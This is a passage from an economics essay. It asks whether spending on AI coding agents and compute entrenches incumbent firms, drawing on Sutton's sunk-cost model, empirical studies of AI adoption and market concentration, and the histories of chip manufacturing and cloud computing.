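# Does spending on AI engineering protect established firms? Compute, entry and market concentration

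## The argument that spending on AI protects established firms

One of the oldest questions in industrial economics is whether a firm that already has money can use it to keep others out. Coding agents have revived this question. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs, tests and corrects software over many steps with little human help. Firms pay for its work by usage, much as they pay for electricity. The supplier bills by the token (the unit of text in which AI models read and write), and producing tokens takes compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs the models. A firm that wants more design, code and testing can buy more this week, whereas a few years ago it had to find and hire engineers and wait while they learned the product.

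One argument holds that AI favours firms that are already rich. The quality of a product depends largely on the engineering that goes into it. Firms can buy engineering by paying for the compute that runs coding agents, so quality comes to depend on the size of the compute budget. An incumbent (a firm already established in a market) has revenue from its customers, so it can afford a larger budget than an entrant (a start-up or a large company from another industry that is new to the market). The incumbent therefore has the better product and keeps its customers, whose payments fund the next round of spending. Each round increases the catch-up cost, which is what a later entrant must pay to reach the quality the incumbent has today. After enough rounds, no entrant can raise that much money, or no investor thinks it worth providing.

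That reasoning leads to two predictions, that few firms will survive and that the survivors will be today's leaders. Economists treat these separately, as concentration and persistence. Concentration is the share of a market's sales that goes to its largest firms, often the largest four. Persistence is whether the same firms stay on top over time. American supermarkets had concentration without much persistence. Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, found that concentration in the trade had stayed roughly stable for at least 25 years, although the identities of the dominant chains had changed substantially. Shoppers worried about prices care how many chains there are, while a chain's shareholders care whether theirs is one of them.

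### Schumpeter, Brooks and "Bitter Economics"

The idea that firms could make innovation routine is much older than AI. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter described the entrepreneur as someone who gets untried things done despite resistance, and argued that this function was dying out. Technical progress was becoming the business of "teams of trained specialists who turn out what is required". Firms could calculate what had once taken a flash of genius, and consumers had almost stopped resisting things just because they were new. Schumpeter compared the entrepreneur with the general. Napoleon had to be present on his battlefields, but the modern commander is an office worker who is not always hard to replace. Schumpeter expected the giant firm to push out small and medium-sized firms and eventually the entrepreneur. Yet in a passage that Lazonick quotes, he called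 the large-scale enterprise "the most powerful engine" of progress.

People who cite Schumpeter on this point tend to leave out his prediction that, if progress becomes automatic, owners' income will shrink towards the wages of ordinary administration, apart from some lingering monopoly gains. This prediction counts against the argument that AI spending protects an incumbent's profits, because if every firm can buy engineering by the token, a firm won't earn more than others merely because it has bought some.

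Langlois (2026), an economist at the University of Connecticut, thinks Schumpeter's forecast was wrong. Langlois shows that Schumpeter already held the view in an essay of 1920–21, so it cannot have come from watching American corporations in later years. Corporate laboratories produced many important ideas and a few innovations, but in Langlois's account they were not the main driver of post-war growth. On this reading, Schumpeter wrongly supposed that scientific knowledge could replace knowledge of particular circumstances, such as what consumers may want, which technologies are available and how to recombine them. Coding agents most directly affect the work that Schumpeter's specialists did, which was making what someone had already asked for. If knowing what to ask for is what is scarce, a larger compute budget protects established firms less than the argument implies.

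For a long time, money was a poor substitute for skill in software. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, gave the classic explanation in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to be taught by the people already doing the work, and some tasks cannot be divided. Coordination also gets harder as a team grows, because ten programmers form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. Rich firms could triple their staff and slow a project down, which gave small teams some protection against them.

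Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in a16z's *Bitter Economics* that AI lifts this limit. The title plays on the "bitter lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that the AI methods that use compute most directly end up beating cleverer ones. Casado's economic corollary is that the industry is now building systems that "turn large amounts of capital into working solutions". On his account, software companies before AI were limited by their ability to gather and coordinate talented people rather than by capital, and too much funding usually harmed a start-up. AI projects absorb far more money with far smaller teams. For a large class of technical problems, the remaining questions are whether there are enough data and chips to solve the problem and whether the solution will earn back its cost.

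Casado is an investor and acknowledges that the essay's lesson is welcome to investors, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. The essay is also mostly about companies that build AI systems, where money pays for training and running models. Casado discusses the use of AI to write ordinary software only briefly, and limits the productivity gain to certain classes of problems. More importantly, Casado never concludes that incumbents win. The essay predicts that investors will put more money into some sectors earlier, and that young companies there will grow faster and burn more cash. The premise that money buys working products therefore supports the prediction of a rush of well-funded entrants as much as the prediction that a few established giants will dominate.

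Joshi (2026), in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business*, does favour the giants, but for a different reason. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have put $1.1 trillion into AI infrastructure since 2023 and plan another $745 billion in 2026. Joshi argues that as AI models become interchangeable, the advantage passes to whoever can finance, build and run data centres most cheaply, and the technology giants have the strongest balance sheets and the cheapest capital. This does not fit well with the argument about quality, in which the rich firm wins because its product is better than its rivals'. Joshi's article, an opinion piece by a business school professor, also contains an example that counts against its thesis. Google, with the chip company Broadcom and several Wall Street firms, assembled a $200 billion financing structure to pay for the chips and data centres of Anthropic,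 an AI developer that began only in 2021, so an entrant does not need a large balance sheet of its own if a giant will help finance it.

### Five conditions

For AI spending to protect the incumbents in a given market, five things have to be true there.

1. More spending keeps buying quality. Economists would say that the returns to spending (how much quality improves when a firm spends more on producing it) must hold up at large budgets. If $50 million buys all the quality that buyers can notice, a firm with $5 billion has no edge over a firm with $50 million. How far compute buys better software is something researchers can measure.

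2. Buyers pay mainly for that quality. They may care more about price, or about complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs besides the product in order to earn from it: distribution, customer data, trust, regulatory approval. Complementary assets often do protect incumbents, but then the protection comes from them and would be there without the compute budget.

3. Entrants cannot rent the same tools or raise the same money. If the supplier of a coding agent charges everyone the same price per token, and investors will back a newcomer with a good plan, the incumbent's cash gives it little that the newcomer cannot get.

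4. The lead lasts, because catch-up cost stays high. Cheaper compute, better models and imitation all push catch-up cost down. An incumbent that paid $100 million for a product which a rival can reproduce two years later for $10 million has spent the money and lost the lead.

5. Incumbents do spend, and reorganise so that the spending does some good. Cash in the bank has no effect on a product. Managers may hold back to protect an older line of business, or buy coding agents and leave in place the approvals and meetings that slowed their engineers down.

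The first two conditions are mostly about concentration, and the last three are mostly about persistence. This division is based on a model of competition that is more than thirty years old.

### A model of the spending contest

The economist John Sutton (not Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson") developed the model. His 1991 book, *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, combined theory with studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. The theory mainly distinguishes between sunk costs set by technology, such as the cost of building a plant of a certain minimum size, and those that firms set themselves by choosing how much to spend on advertising or research. Sutton's *Market Structure* (2007) reviews the literature that grew out of the book. This literature is called the "bounds approach" because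 it seeks a minimum level of concentration and does not try to predict the exact level.

Take first the case in which technology sets the sunk cost. Buyers spend a total of S on the product. N identical firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls until buyers take all of it (economists call this Cournot competition). Under the model's assumptions about demand, a firm's profit margin, as a fraction of its price, equals its share of sales. With N equal firms both are 1/N, so each firm earns S/N² before it has paid its sunk cost. Firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover the cost of entry, F. That gives a formula which Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take as their starting point:

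N = √(S/F)

With F at $100 million, a market with sales of $900 million holds three firms, and one with sales of $3.6 billion holds six. The number of firms grows more slowly than the market because each new firm takes sales from the others and also forces prices down. But the number has no upper limit, so concentration falls towards zero as the market grows.

Now let the firms choose their quality. They enter, then pay for whatever quality they want, then sell. Buyers look for the most quality per dollar, so a product that is twice as good can charge twice as much. Call the quality of firm i uᵢ. Its earnings before the cost of quality are

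S × [1 − (N − 1) / (uᵢ Σ 1/uⱼ)]²

where Σ 1/uⱼ is the sum of 1/quality over all N firms. The expression in square brackets is firm i's share of sales. It enters as a square for the same reason as before: the margin equals the share, so a firm that gains share earns more on each sale as well. When all the qualities are equal, the bracket comes to 1/N and the earnings to S/N², as in the first case. Quality u costs u^β, where β (beta) is a number that describes how steeply the cost climbs.

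The number of firms follows in four steps.

1. Work out what a little more quality earns. Suppose all rivals have quality u and firm i has r times as much. Its share is then 1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)r). Starting from r = 1, its earnings rise with r at the rate 2S(N − 1)²/N³.

2. Work out what it costs. Starting from r = 1, the cost of quality rises with r at the rate β × u^β.

3. No firm wants to change its quality when the two rates are equal, so 2S(N − 1)²/N³ = β × u^β.

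4. Firms enter until earnings only just cover the cost of quality, so S/N² = u^β. Put S/N² in place of u^β in the third step, and S appears on both sides and cancels.

What remains is 2(N − 1)²/N = β, or, written another way,

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

Market size has dropped out. A larger market raises the reward for quality, firms raise their spending in proportion, and no room opens up for another firm. (Ellickson's version adds a fixed entry fee on top of the cost of quality. The fee affects the number of firms in small markets and ceases to matter in large ones.)

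Suppose β is 8/3. Then N is 3, since 3 + 1/3 − 2 = 4/3. With sales of $900 million, each of the three firms spends $100 million on quality. If sales rise to $3.6 billion, there are still three firms, and each spends $400 million. With a fixed entry cost of $100 million, the $900 million market also had three firms, but the same rise in sales increased the number to six.

Six firms cannot share the larger market here, because each could gain by outspending the others. Suppose each spends $100 million, earns $100 million and breaks even. If one firm then raises its quality by 10 percent, which at β = 8/3 costs it another $29 million, its share of sales rises from 16.7 to 23.1 percent and its earnings rise from $100 million to about $192 million. The other five now earn about $85 million each on an outlay of $100 million, so they must spend more or leave. The only equilibrium is three firms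 spending $400 million each. A fourth firm that matched their spending would lose money, earning $225 million on its $400 million. A fourth firm with less than two-thirds of their quality would sell nothing, because even at a price that only covered its production cost, it would offer buyers less quality per dollar.

### What beta means for AI

The parameter β is the percentage by which cost rises when quality rises by one percent. When β is low, extra spending raises quality a lot, and the market can support only a few firms. The table gives the number of firms for several values of β.

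| β | Extra quality from doubling the spending | Firms in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 2.67 | 30% | 3 |
| 4.5 | 17% | 4 |
| 8.33 | 9% | 6 |
| 16.2 | 4% | 10 |

In these terms, Brooks's law describes an industry with a high β. Past a certain point, extra money bought almost no extra quality, so competing on spending could not reduce the number of firms. If Casado is right about AI, β has fallen for at least some kinds of product, and those markets should end up with fewer firms.

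Cheaper engineering is not the same as a lower β, though, and coding agents may well do more to reduce the cost of engineering than to reduce β. Suppose the price of any given level of quality halves for everyone. In the derivation, this changes both sides in the same way and cancels, just as market size did. The $900 million market would still have three firms, each spending $100 million, and buyers would get products about 30 percent better. Cheaper software development therefore does not by itself imply more or fewer firms. The number of firms depends on whether spending a second $100 million still visibly improves the product.

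The result also depends on the second condition, that buyers respond strongly enough to quality. In a simpler model, prices are fixed and each firm's share of buyers is its spending raised to some power e, divided by the sum of the same expression for all firms. A higher e means that buyers respond more strongly to what the spending buys. In a very large market with e above 1, the number of firms settles at e/(e − 1), which is three when e is 1.5. If e is 1 or below, the number of firms rises without limit as the market grows, however hard they compete on quality.

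A market with few firms is not necessarily bad for its customers either. In an example by Ford and Stern, firms spend nothing on quality until the market reaches a certain size. Beyond that size, they begin to outspend each other, the number of firms slowly falls and prices rise, but quality rises faster than price. The same happens in the $3.6 billion market above. Three firms spending $400 million each would charge 25 percent more than six firms spending $100 million each, but their products would be 68 percent better, so each dollar would buy about a third more quality. Both calculations depend on the model's assumption about how buyers value quality, and customers who were content with the simpler, cheaper product can no longer buy it.

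There is evidence that real markets have such floors. Ellickson compared American supermarket chains with small grocery stores. The chains compete by building larger stores that stock more products, which is sunk spending on quality, while small grocers compete mostly on location. As cities grow, the estimated floor under the combined share of the four largest firms levels off above 30 percent among supermarkets but falls below 10 percent among small grocers. Ellickson also proved that the model's result holds when firms spend to lower unit costs instead of raising quality. This matters for AI because a firm may use compute to lower its operating costs without changing its product.

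### Which firms survive

Nothing in the model favours an incumbent. Every firm faces the same β, pays the same price for quality, raises whatever money it needs and chooses its quality at the same time as its rivals. The third of the five conditions therefore fails completely, yet the market still ends up with three firms. Renting compute to every firm on equal terms would not prevent this kind of concentration, and would only leave open which three firms survive.

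Sinking the money first gives some protection. Once three firms have paid $400 million each, a fourth that has to pay the same will stay away. But the protection lasts only while matching them remains expensive. Suppose that two years later anyone can produce the same quality for $200 million. If a fourth firm matches the other three, each of the four earns $225 million. The newcomer makes a profit, while the incumbents earn that amount on products that cost them $400 million each. A lead can outlast such a fall in costs only if something carries over from one generation of the product to the next, such as code that is hard to rewrite, customer data or a reputation. Where each generation needs fresh spending, a newcomer can replace one of the three firms, leaving the market just as concentrated.

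How incumbents react to a challenger also matters, but theory does not settle how they will. A leader whose lead is shrinking may fight harder or give up. Ellickson shows that in John Sutton's basic model, a firm's best response to a small improvement by a rival is to spend slightly less on its own quality. The supermarket chains instead enlarged their stores where competitors ran larger ones. Ellickson explains the difference by allowing better stores to attract spending that would otherwise have gone to other goods, which the basic model rules out.

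Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, examined how long market leaders last by following 45 Japanese industries over 23 years and comparing them with a benchmark in which market shares move about at random from their current level. In at least some of the industries, leaders lasted longer than the benchmark predicts. This fits the view, which economists associate with the business historian Alfred Chandler, that leading firms have organisational abilities that change only slowly. Consumer brands look less secure. *Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership*, a summary from the Advertising Research Foundation, describes a study of market leaders in 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leading brands lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of category, and those that lost it very rarely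 regained it. Leaders in the later decades lasted less time than those in the earlier ones, and this change came well before AI could have contributed to it.

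## What industry statistics show about AI and concentration, 2010–2025

If AI spending protects established firms, industries that invested heavily in AI should have become more concentrated than those that did not. US industries followed this pattern in the 2010s but not between 2019 and 2025. In the later period, however, markups (prices relative to the cost of producing one more unit) rose more in the industries that increased their AI hiring most.

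### Listed companies in the 2010s

No comprehensive record shows what each American company spends on AI, so Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, counted specialists instead. They used a database of résumés covering about 64 percent of full-time employment in the United States to calculate the share of each publicly traded company's staff with skills such as machine learning or computer vision. AI jobs as a share of all jobs grew more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2018. The growth was strongest at companies that were already large and at those with more cash.

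Companies that hired more AI specialists grew faster. A company whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than average, putting it in roughly the top sixth, had 19.5 percent more sales and 18 percent more employees after eight years. The timing suggests that the hiring caused the growth, because sales rose two to three years after the hiring and followed no unusual trend before it. Babina and colleagues also found that companies that had long recruited from universities with strong AI research, and could therefore find specialists more easily, outgrew others after 2010 but not before.

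The growth came from new products. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring was associated with about 13 percent more trademarks and 23 percent more product patents, but not with lower average operating costs or higher productivity. The companies that were largest at the start gained much more than the rest. Babina and colleagues think this is because large companies own more data, which the AI of that period needed to make useful predictions.

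In a comparison of 275 industries outside the technology sectors, the largest firm's share of sales rose by an extra 1.4 percentage points where AI hiring was one standard deviation higher. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration rose by an extra 0.012. This index adds up the squares of all firms' market shares, so it equals 1 for a monopoly and 1/N for N firms of equal size. Both effects are small and significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong up to one time in ten. Census data that include unlisted firms show the same pattern, and in those data the four largest firms clearly gained share.

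Large firms with cash invested in AI, brought out more products and gained share, which seems to fit the argument that spending on AI engineering protects established firms. But in 2015 companies could not buy engineering by the token. They had to recruit scarce specialists and own data for them to work on, and both requirements favoured large firms whatever their compute budgets. Coding agents reduce the need to recruit specialists but do little to reduce the need to own data.

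### Cheaper computing in China

Evidence from China in the same decade helps to separate the effect of cheap computing from the effect of AI. The price of computing power rented over the internet fell sharply there in 2013. The government had begun to let Amazon, Microsoft and IBM offer cloud services (rented computing, storage and software) through Chinese partners, and domestic providers joined a long price war. In *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025) used the official register of all Chinese firms to follow 89 industries from 2007 to 2018. They measured each industry's dependence on cloud services by the share of its firms whose registered line of business in 2012 included words such as "online" or "software". They measured dependence on AI in the same way, using terms from a standard textbook.

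After the price fell, more firms entered, left and merged in industries that relied on cloud services, and concentration declined. In industries that relied on AI, concentration rose. Entry there did not change, but small firms became more likely to close, and medium-sized and large firms less likely. Equity investment increased for medium-sized and large firms in the cloud-dependent industries, but only for large firms in the AI-dependent ones.

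Lu and colleagues attribute the contrast to costs. Cloud services let a firm pay for computing as it grows instead of buying servers before it has any customers. AI at that time raised the cost of getting started, because a firm also needed specialists and a large stock of data. Cheaper compute therefore helped newcomers where computing was the main obstacle, but otherwise helped established firms.

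The Chinese results need some caution. In July 2013 the government also issued guidance encouraging small and medium-sized firms to use cloud services, so policy may account for part of the fall in concentration. The AI measure is based on firms' registered lines of business, which describe what they sell, so it may include suppliers of AI as well as users. Some American research, cited by economists at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, finds that cheaper cloud computing favoured large firms with plenty of data.

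### The link disappears after 2018

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) have since extended the American evidence to 2025 in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, which measures AI use from job advertisements. The data come from Lightcast, which gathers advertisements from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites that together carry an estimated 60 to 70 percent of American vacancies. An advertisement counts as AI-related if its title, description or skills list contains a keyword from a fixed list. The list includes terms for older techniques, such as computer vision, and keywords suggested by ChatGPT for generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images). The AI-related share of advertisements rose from about 0.5 percent in 2010 to over 2.5 percent in 2025.

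Firooz and colleagues measured how much this share changed in each industry over a whole period, then tested whether concentration among listed firms had changed more where AI hiring had risen more. They compared industries only within the same broad sector and controlled for sales, employment and wages at the start of the period. The table gives the change in concentration associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring. Their main results cover industries with at least five listed firms, and an appendix repeats the analysis for all industries.

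| | 2010–18, five or more firms | 2019–25, five or more firms | 2010–18, all industries | 2019–25, all industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.056 | −0.018 |
| Concentration index (logarithm) | 0.262 | 0.006 | 0.204 | −0.025 |
| Markup (logarithm) | 0.052 | 0.042 | −0.002 | 0.035 |

In the main sample for 2010–18, the largest firm's share rose by an extra 8.1 percentage points and the index by about 30 percent. Babina and colleagues also found a positive link, but their estimate for the largest firm was only 1.4 points, so the size of the link in the 2010s is uncertain. In 2019–25 both links are close to zero. The later estimate for the largest firm is precise enough to rule out a rise near 8 points, but not one of 1.4 points.

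Markups rose by roughly 5 percent more in AI-hiring industries in 2010–18 and by 4 percent more in 2019–25. Firooz and colleagues conclude that AI hiring and markups have been linked since 2010, but their appendix only partly supports this. When all industries are included, the link still appears in 2019–25 but is close to zero (−0.002) in 2010–18. Babina and colleagues also found no change in markups at the companies that invested in AI in those earlier years.

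Even that link does not prove that firms earn more. Firooz and colleagues calculate the markup from sales and the cost of goods sold, which generally excludes research and other overheads. If a company replaces production staff with AI systems and books the systems as overhead, its measured markup rises even when its profit does not. In John Sutton's model, firms that spend heavily on quality charge high markups but only break even.

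The link with concentration may also have faded partly because job advertisements have become a worse measure of AI use, and a worse measure tends to produce weaker correlations. In 2015 a company that wanted AI had to advertise for people who could build it, but by 2025 it could give every programmer a coding agent without placing an advertisement that mentioned AI. The sales figures are also limited to listed firms, so they leave out any start-up that takes customers from an industry's leader unless it lists its own shares.

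### A model in which concentration rises and then falls

Firooz and colleagues take the change at face value and offer a model to explain it. The model has a fixed population of firms that differ in productivity, each selling its own variety of a product. Productive firms have lower costs and sell more, and the more a firm sells, the less its customers react to its price. If q is a firm's output relative to what it would be if all firms were alike, then

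price elasticity = 7.21 × q^(−0.24)

markup = elasticity / (elasticity − 1)

The elasticity is the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by one percent. The firm charges 16 percent above its cost at q = 1 and about 20 percent above its cost at q = 2.

Each firm can produce with ordinary labour alone or add AI, which lowers the cost of each unit. Adding AI has a fixed cost, which covers reorganising production, training staff and securing data. The total saving grows with the number of units sold, while the fixed cost grows much less, so large firms adopt first.

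Suppose a large firm sells 5 million units at a cost of $10 each, a small firm sells 500,000 at $11 each, and adopting AI costs either firm $1 million. At first, AI saves $1 per unit. The large firm adopts it because it would save $5 million, but the small firm does not because it would save only $500,000. The gap between their unit costs widens from $1 to $2, and the large firm gains customers. Then AI improves until it saves $3 per unit. The small firm now adopts it too, since it would save $1.5 million. Its unit cost falls from $11 to $8, while the large firm's falls from $9 to $7. The gap returns to $1, and the small firm wins back customers.

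Firooz and colleagues call the gain to existing users the AI-usage channel and the arrival of new users the AI-adoption channel. While few firms use AI, the usage channel is stronger and concentration rises. As more firms adopt AI, the adoption channel becomes the stronger one and concentration falls. In the full model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. It rises and then falls whether adoption spreads because AI gets better and cheaper or because the fixed cost falls. The pattern also holds when firms can improve AI with their own data, which favours large firms.

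The turning point depends partly on the measure of concentration, which is the share of sales held by the largest 10 percent of firms. Until a tenth of all firms have adopted, every new adopter belongs to that top group and adds to its share. Only later adopters can take sales away from it. The share of the top 1 percent also rises and then falls, but it need not peak at the same adoption rate.

Markups do not necessarily fall when concentration does. When AI gets cheaper, firms that use it have lower costs and keep part of the saving as a wider margin. They also take sales from firms without AI, which tend to be small and to have low markups. In a hypothetical market, large firms have 50 percent of sales at a markup of 20 percent, medium-sized firms have 20 percent at a markup of 14 percent, and small firms have 30 percent at a markup of 11 percent. The average markup, weighted by sales,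 is 16.1 percent. The medium-sized firms then adopt AI, and their share rises to 27 percent and their markup to 17 percent. The large firms' share falls to 48 percent, with no change in their markup, and the small firms' share falls to 25 percent, with their markup down to 10 percent. The market is now less concentrated, but the average markup has risen to 16.7 percent.

If adoption spreads because the fixed cost falls, the average markup in the model instead rises at first and later declines. Firooz and colleagues infer from the steady link between adoption and markups that better and cheaper AI has been the main cause of adoption. Recent prices fit that reading. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that a quality-adjusted index of language model prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. The brief adds that AI agents use far more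 tokens for each task, so the total cost of using AI may be rising for the firms that rely on it most.

### How near the economy is to the turning point

According to a Census Bureau survey, about 18 percent of American businesses used AI in at least one part of their work between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Since the share of businesses using AI is above 15 percent, Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further.

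That forecast rests on a narrow margin. The model's parameters were set to match the survey, but the match is not exact, and only 15.2 percent of firms in the model use AI. The model therefore places the United States almost exactly at the top of the hump, where a little more adoption hardly changes concentration in either direction. Estimates of adoption also vary widely. The paper cites a survey of senior executives in four countries, including the United States, in which about 70 percent of firms actively used AI. The paper is marked as an incomplete draft, so these figures may change.

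Other countries' surveys support the model's assumption that large firms adopt first. Calvino and colleagues (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, found this pattern for AI and other advanced technologies across 15 countries, and it was not because large firms cluster in industries that use more technology. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, a 2026 briefing from the International Council for Small Business, gives figures for the OECD countries:

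| Size of firm | Using AI in 2023 | Using AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% |

The briefing stresses that small firms fell a further 11 percentage points behind large ones in AI use. The same numbers can also support the conclusion that small firms are catching up, because large firms were more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023 but only three times as likely in 2025. Many smaller firms are starting to use AI, which is what matters for the adoption channel.

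These surveys count AI users, not spending. A shop that drafts e-mails with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of coding agents, but the argument about compute budgets depends on how much each firm spends. The model is limited in a similar way because its firms can use AI to cut costs but cannot outspend each other on quality, and the fixed cost of adoption does not grow when a rival invests more. In John Sutton's terms, that fixed cost is a sunk cost set by technology, so the model leaves out the competition in spending that could keep the number of firms small. The model also treats AI as a way to cut costs, which fits poorly with the 2010s, a period for which Babina and colleagues found new products but no cost savings.

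The model is of little use for judging whether market leadership persists. It allows no new producers of goods, so the "entry" that reduces concentration comes from existing smaller firms that start to use AI. It also has no time dimension, so no firm can fall behind and later recover. Every firm pays the same price for AI, which rules out volume discounts for large customers and preferential access to the best models. The statistics are not much more useful, because they do not show whether an industry's largest firm in 2025 also led it in 2019.

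### Firms that use AI and firms that develop it

Job advertisement data also group companies that use AI, such as a retailer hiring machine-learning engineers to forecast demand, with companies that develop it, such as a software company hiring them to build a product for sale. *Competition in the age of AI* (Calligaris and colleagues, 2026), an OECD study that uses several firm-level datasets, separates these groups and also distinguishes generative AI from earlier kinds.

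Users of earlier, non-generative AI showed no significant increase in market power. Developers showed stronger signs of it. Firms that patented AI inventions raised their markups faster, especially in information and communications technology, where AI is itself the product. Sales were more concentrated where a few firms did most of the inventing. Start-ups that develop AI attract plenty of venture capital, but large incumbents often buy them.

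This may help explain the puzzle about markups. Babina and colleagues left out the technology sectors and found no change in markups, whereas Firooz and colleagues report no such exclusion. If AI developers account for much of the recent link between AI hiring and markups, the link shows that selling AI can be profitable but is little evidence of whether buying it protects a manufacturer or a bank. Firooz and colleagues could check this by rerunning their comparison without the technology industries.

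There is less evidence on firms that use generative AI, which includes coding agents. Calligaris and colleagues had to rely on firms' exposure to the technology, meaning how much it could affect their work. They found opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already had strong capabilities. Those capabilities could include skilled staff and good digital systems, which take years to build and cannot be acquired by spending more on tokens.

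Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, dated adoption from when firms installed AI products rather than when they hired specialists. After installation, these firms patented more than firms that had not installed AI products, and other inventors cited their patents more often. The gains were not concentrated among larger firms or those with easy access to finance, which casts doubt on the idea that size or money decides who benefits. Babina and colleagues found a different pattern among companies that built up AI staff in the 2010s, perhaps because buyers need to do less to use a finished product. Patents don't measure sales, though, and a small firm with a good invention may still lack the distribution to earn much from it.

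## Chip factories and cloud computing: expensive capacity that newcomers can rent

Industry statistics rarely show whether a market's leaders changed. Chip making and cloud computing have long enough histories to show both whether the leaders changed and how many firms were left. In both industries, the equipment became too expensive for most firms to own, and the few owners rented it to everyone else. Most users of coding agents also rent their computing capacity, because the agents run in other companies' data centres.

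### The cost of a chip factory

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Each new generation of factory needs more precise machines to fit more transistors (the switches that make up a circuit) into the same area. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, report that the cost of a leading-edge factory (one that can make the latest generation of chips) had risen by 11 percent a year for 25 years. The Next Platform's article on their study, *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* (2019), gives an industry estimate of about $7 billion for a new factory in 2017. At that rate of increase, an equivalent factory would have cost about $500 million in 1992.

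Costs have kept rising. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned website about the industry, describes a $20 billion factory. Such a factory needs at least ten machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost about $180 million each, or about $380 million for the newest type.

About 25 companies could make leading-edge chips in the early 2000s. *Economics after Moore's Law* lists four that could do so by the time a factory cost more than $10 billion: Intel, Samsung, the Taiwanese company TSMC, and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then dropped its plans for the next generation of chips, which left three. Rapidus, a Japanese company that hopes to become the fourth, depends heavily on government money.

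The price of a factory explains only part of this fall. At 11 percent a year, the cost of entry, F, grew 5.3-fold in sixteen years. By the formula √(S/F), that would have reduced 25 firms to about 11 if sales had stayed flat, and to a larger number given that sales grew. The rest of the fall looks more like John Sutton's contest in quality, since a company that fell a generation behind lost the customers who paid most. *Economics after Moore's Law* cites an estimate that the research effort behind each advance in chips grew about eightfold between 1995 and 2015.

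The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chip manufacturing at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and the Chinese company SMIC 5.4 percent, as Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports. These shares give a concentration index of about 0.53, slightly higher than in a market split equally between two firms. The shares include older and simpler chips but exclude the chips that Intel makes for itself.

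### How contract manufacturing opened chip design

Until the late 1980s, a company that wanted to sell chips usually had to own a factory or use a rival's spare capacity. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to make only chips that other companies had designed. The customer's engineers describe what a circuit should do. Design software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires and checks the layout against the manufacturer's rules. The manufacturer then makes the stencils for printing the layout and charges for each wafer.

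The customer still pays in advance for the design, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for an advanced chip, but no longer pays for a factory. TSMC can afford the factory because orders from many customers keep it full.

Contract manufacturing let new firms start designing chips while manufacturing itself was becoming harder to enter. Nvidia, founded in 1993, has never owned a chip factory. Apple moved into chip design from phones and computers, and Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips. AMD, an old rival of Intel, gave up its factories in 2009 and later took customers from Intel with processors made by TSMC.

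Yet easier entry did not keep every part of chip design competitive. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for each layer of the AI supply chain as of July 2026:

| Layer | Leading suppliers | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet printing machines | ASML | 100% |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC | 90% |
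| AI chips | Nvidia | 86% |
| Chip design software | three firms | 74% |
| Cloud computing | three firms | 63% |

Nvidia's competitors can order from the same factories, but Nvidia still sells 86 percent of AI chips, partly because developers have used its programming software since 2007 and would have to replace it if they switched to another company's chips. Nvidia started in computer-game graphics, when Intel was the dominant maker of processors. Renting factory capacity let a newcomer become the leader, but it did not prevent concentration.

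Design software is a second bottleneck. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market, which has a concentration index of 0.20, the same as a market of five equal firms. A new chip company has almost no alternative to these suppliers, because no one can lay out billions of transistors by hand and manufacturers approve particular tools for each of their processes.

How much this matters depends on whether the supplier raises its price or refuses to sell. Akimitsu uses the standard result that a small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of total cost. If design software accounts for 5 percent of a chip's cost, a 20 percent rise in the software's price adds only 1 percent to the cost of the chip. But if the supplier refuses to sell, the chip can't be made at all. Akimitsu makes this argument about minerals such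 as gallium, and it applies equally well to design software. The American government restricted sales of these tools to China from May to July 2025, and Chinese chip designers had few good substitutes during that time.

### How Intel lost its lead

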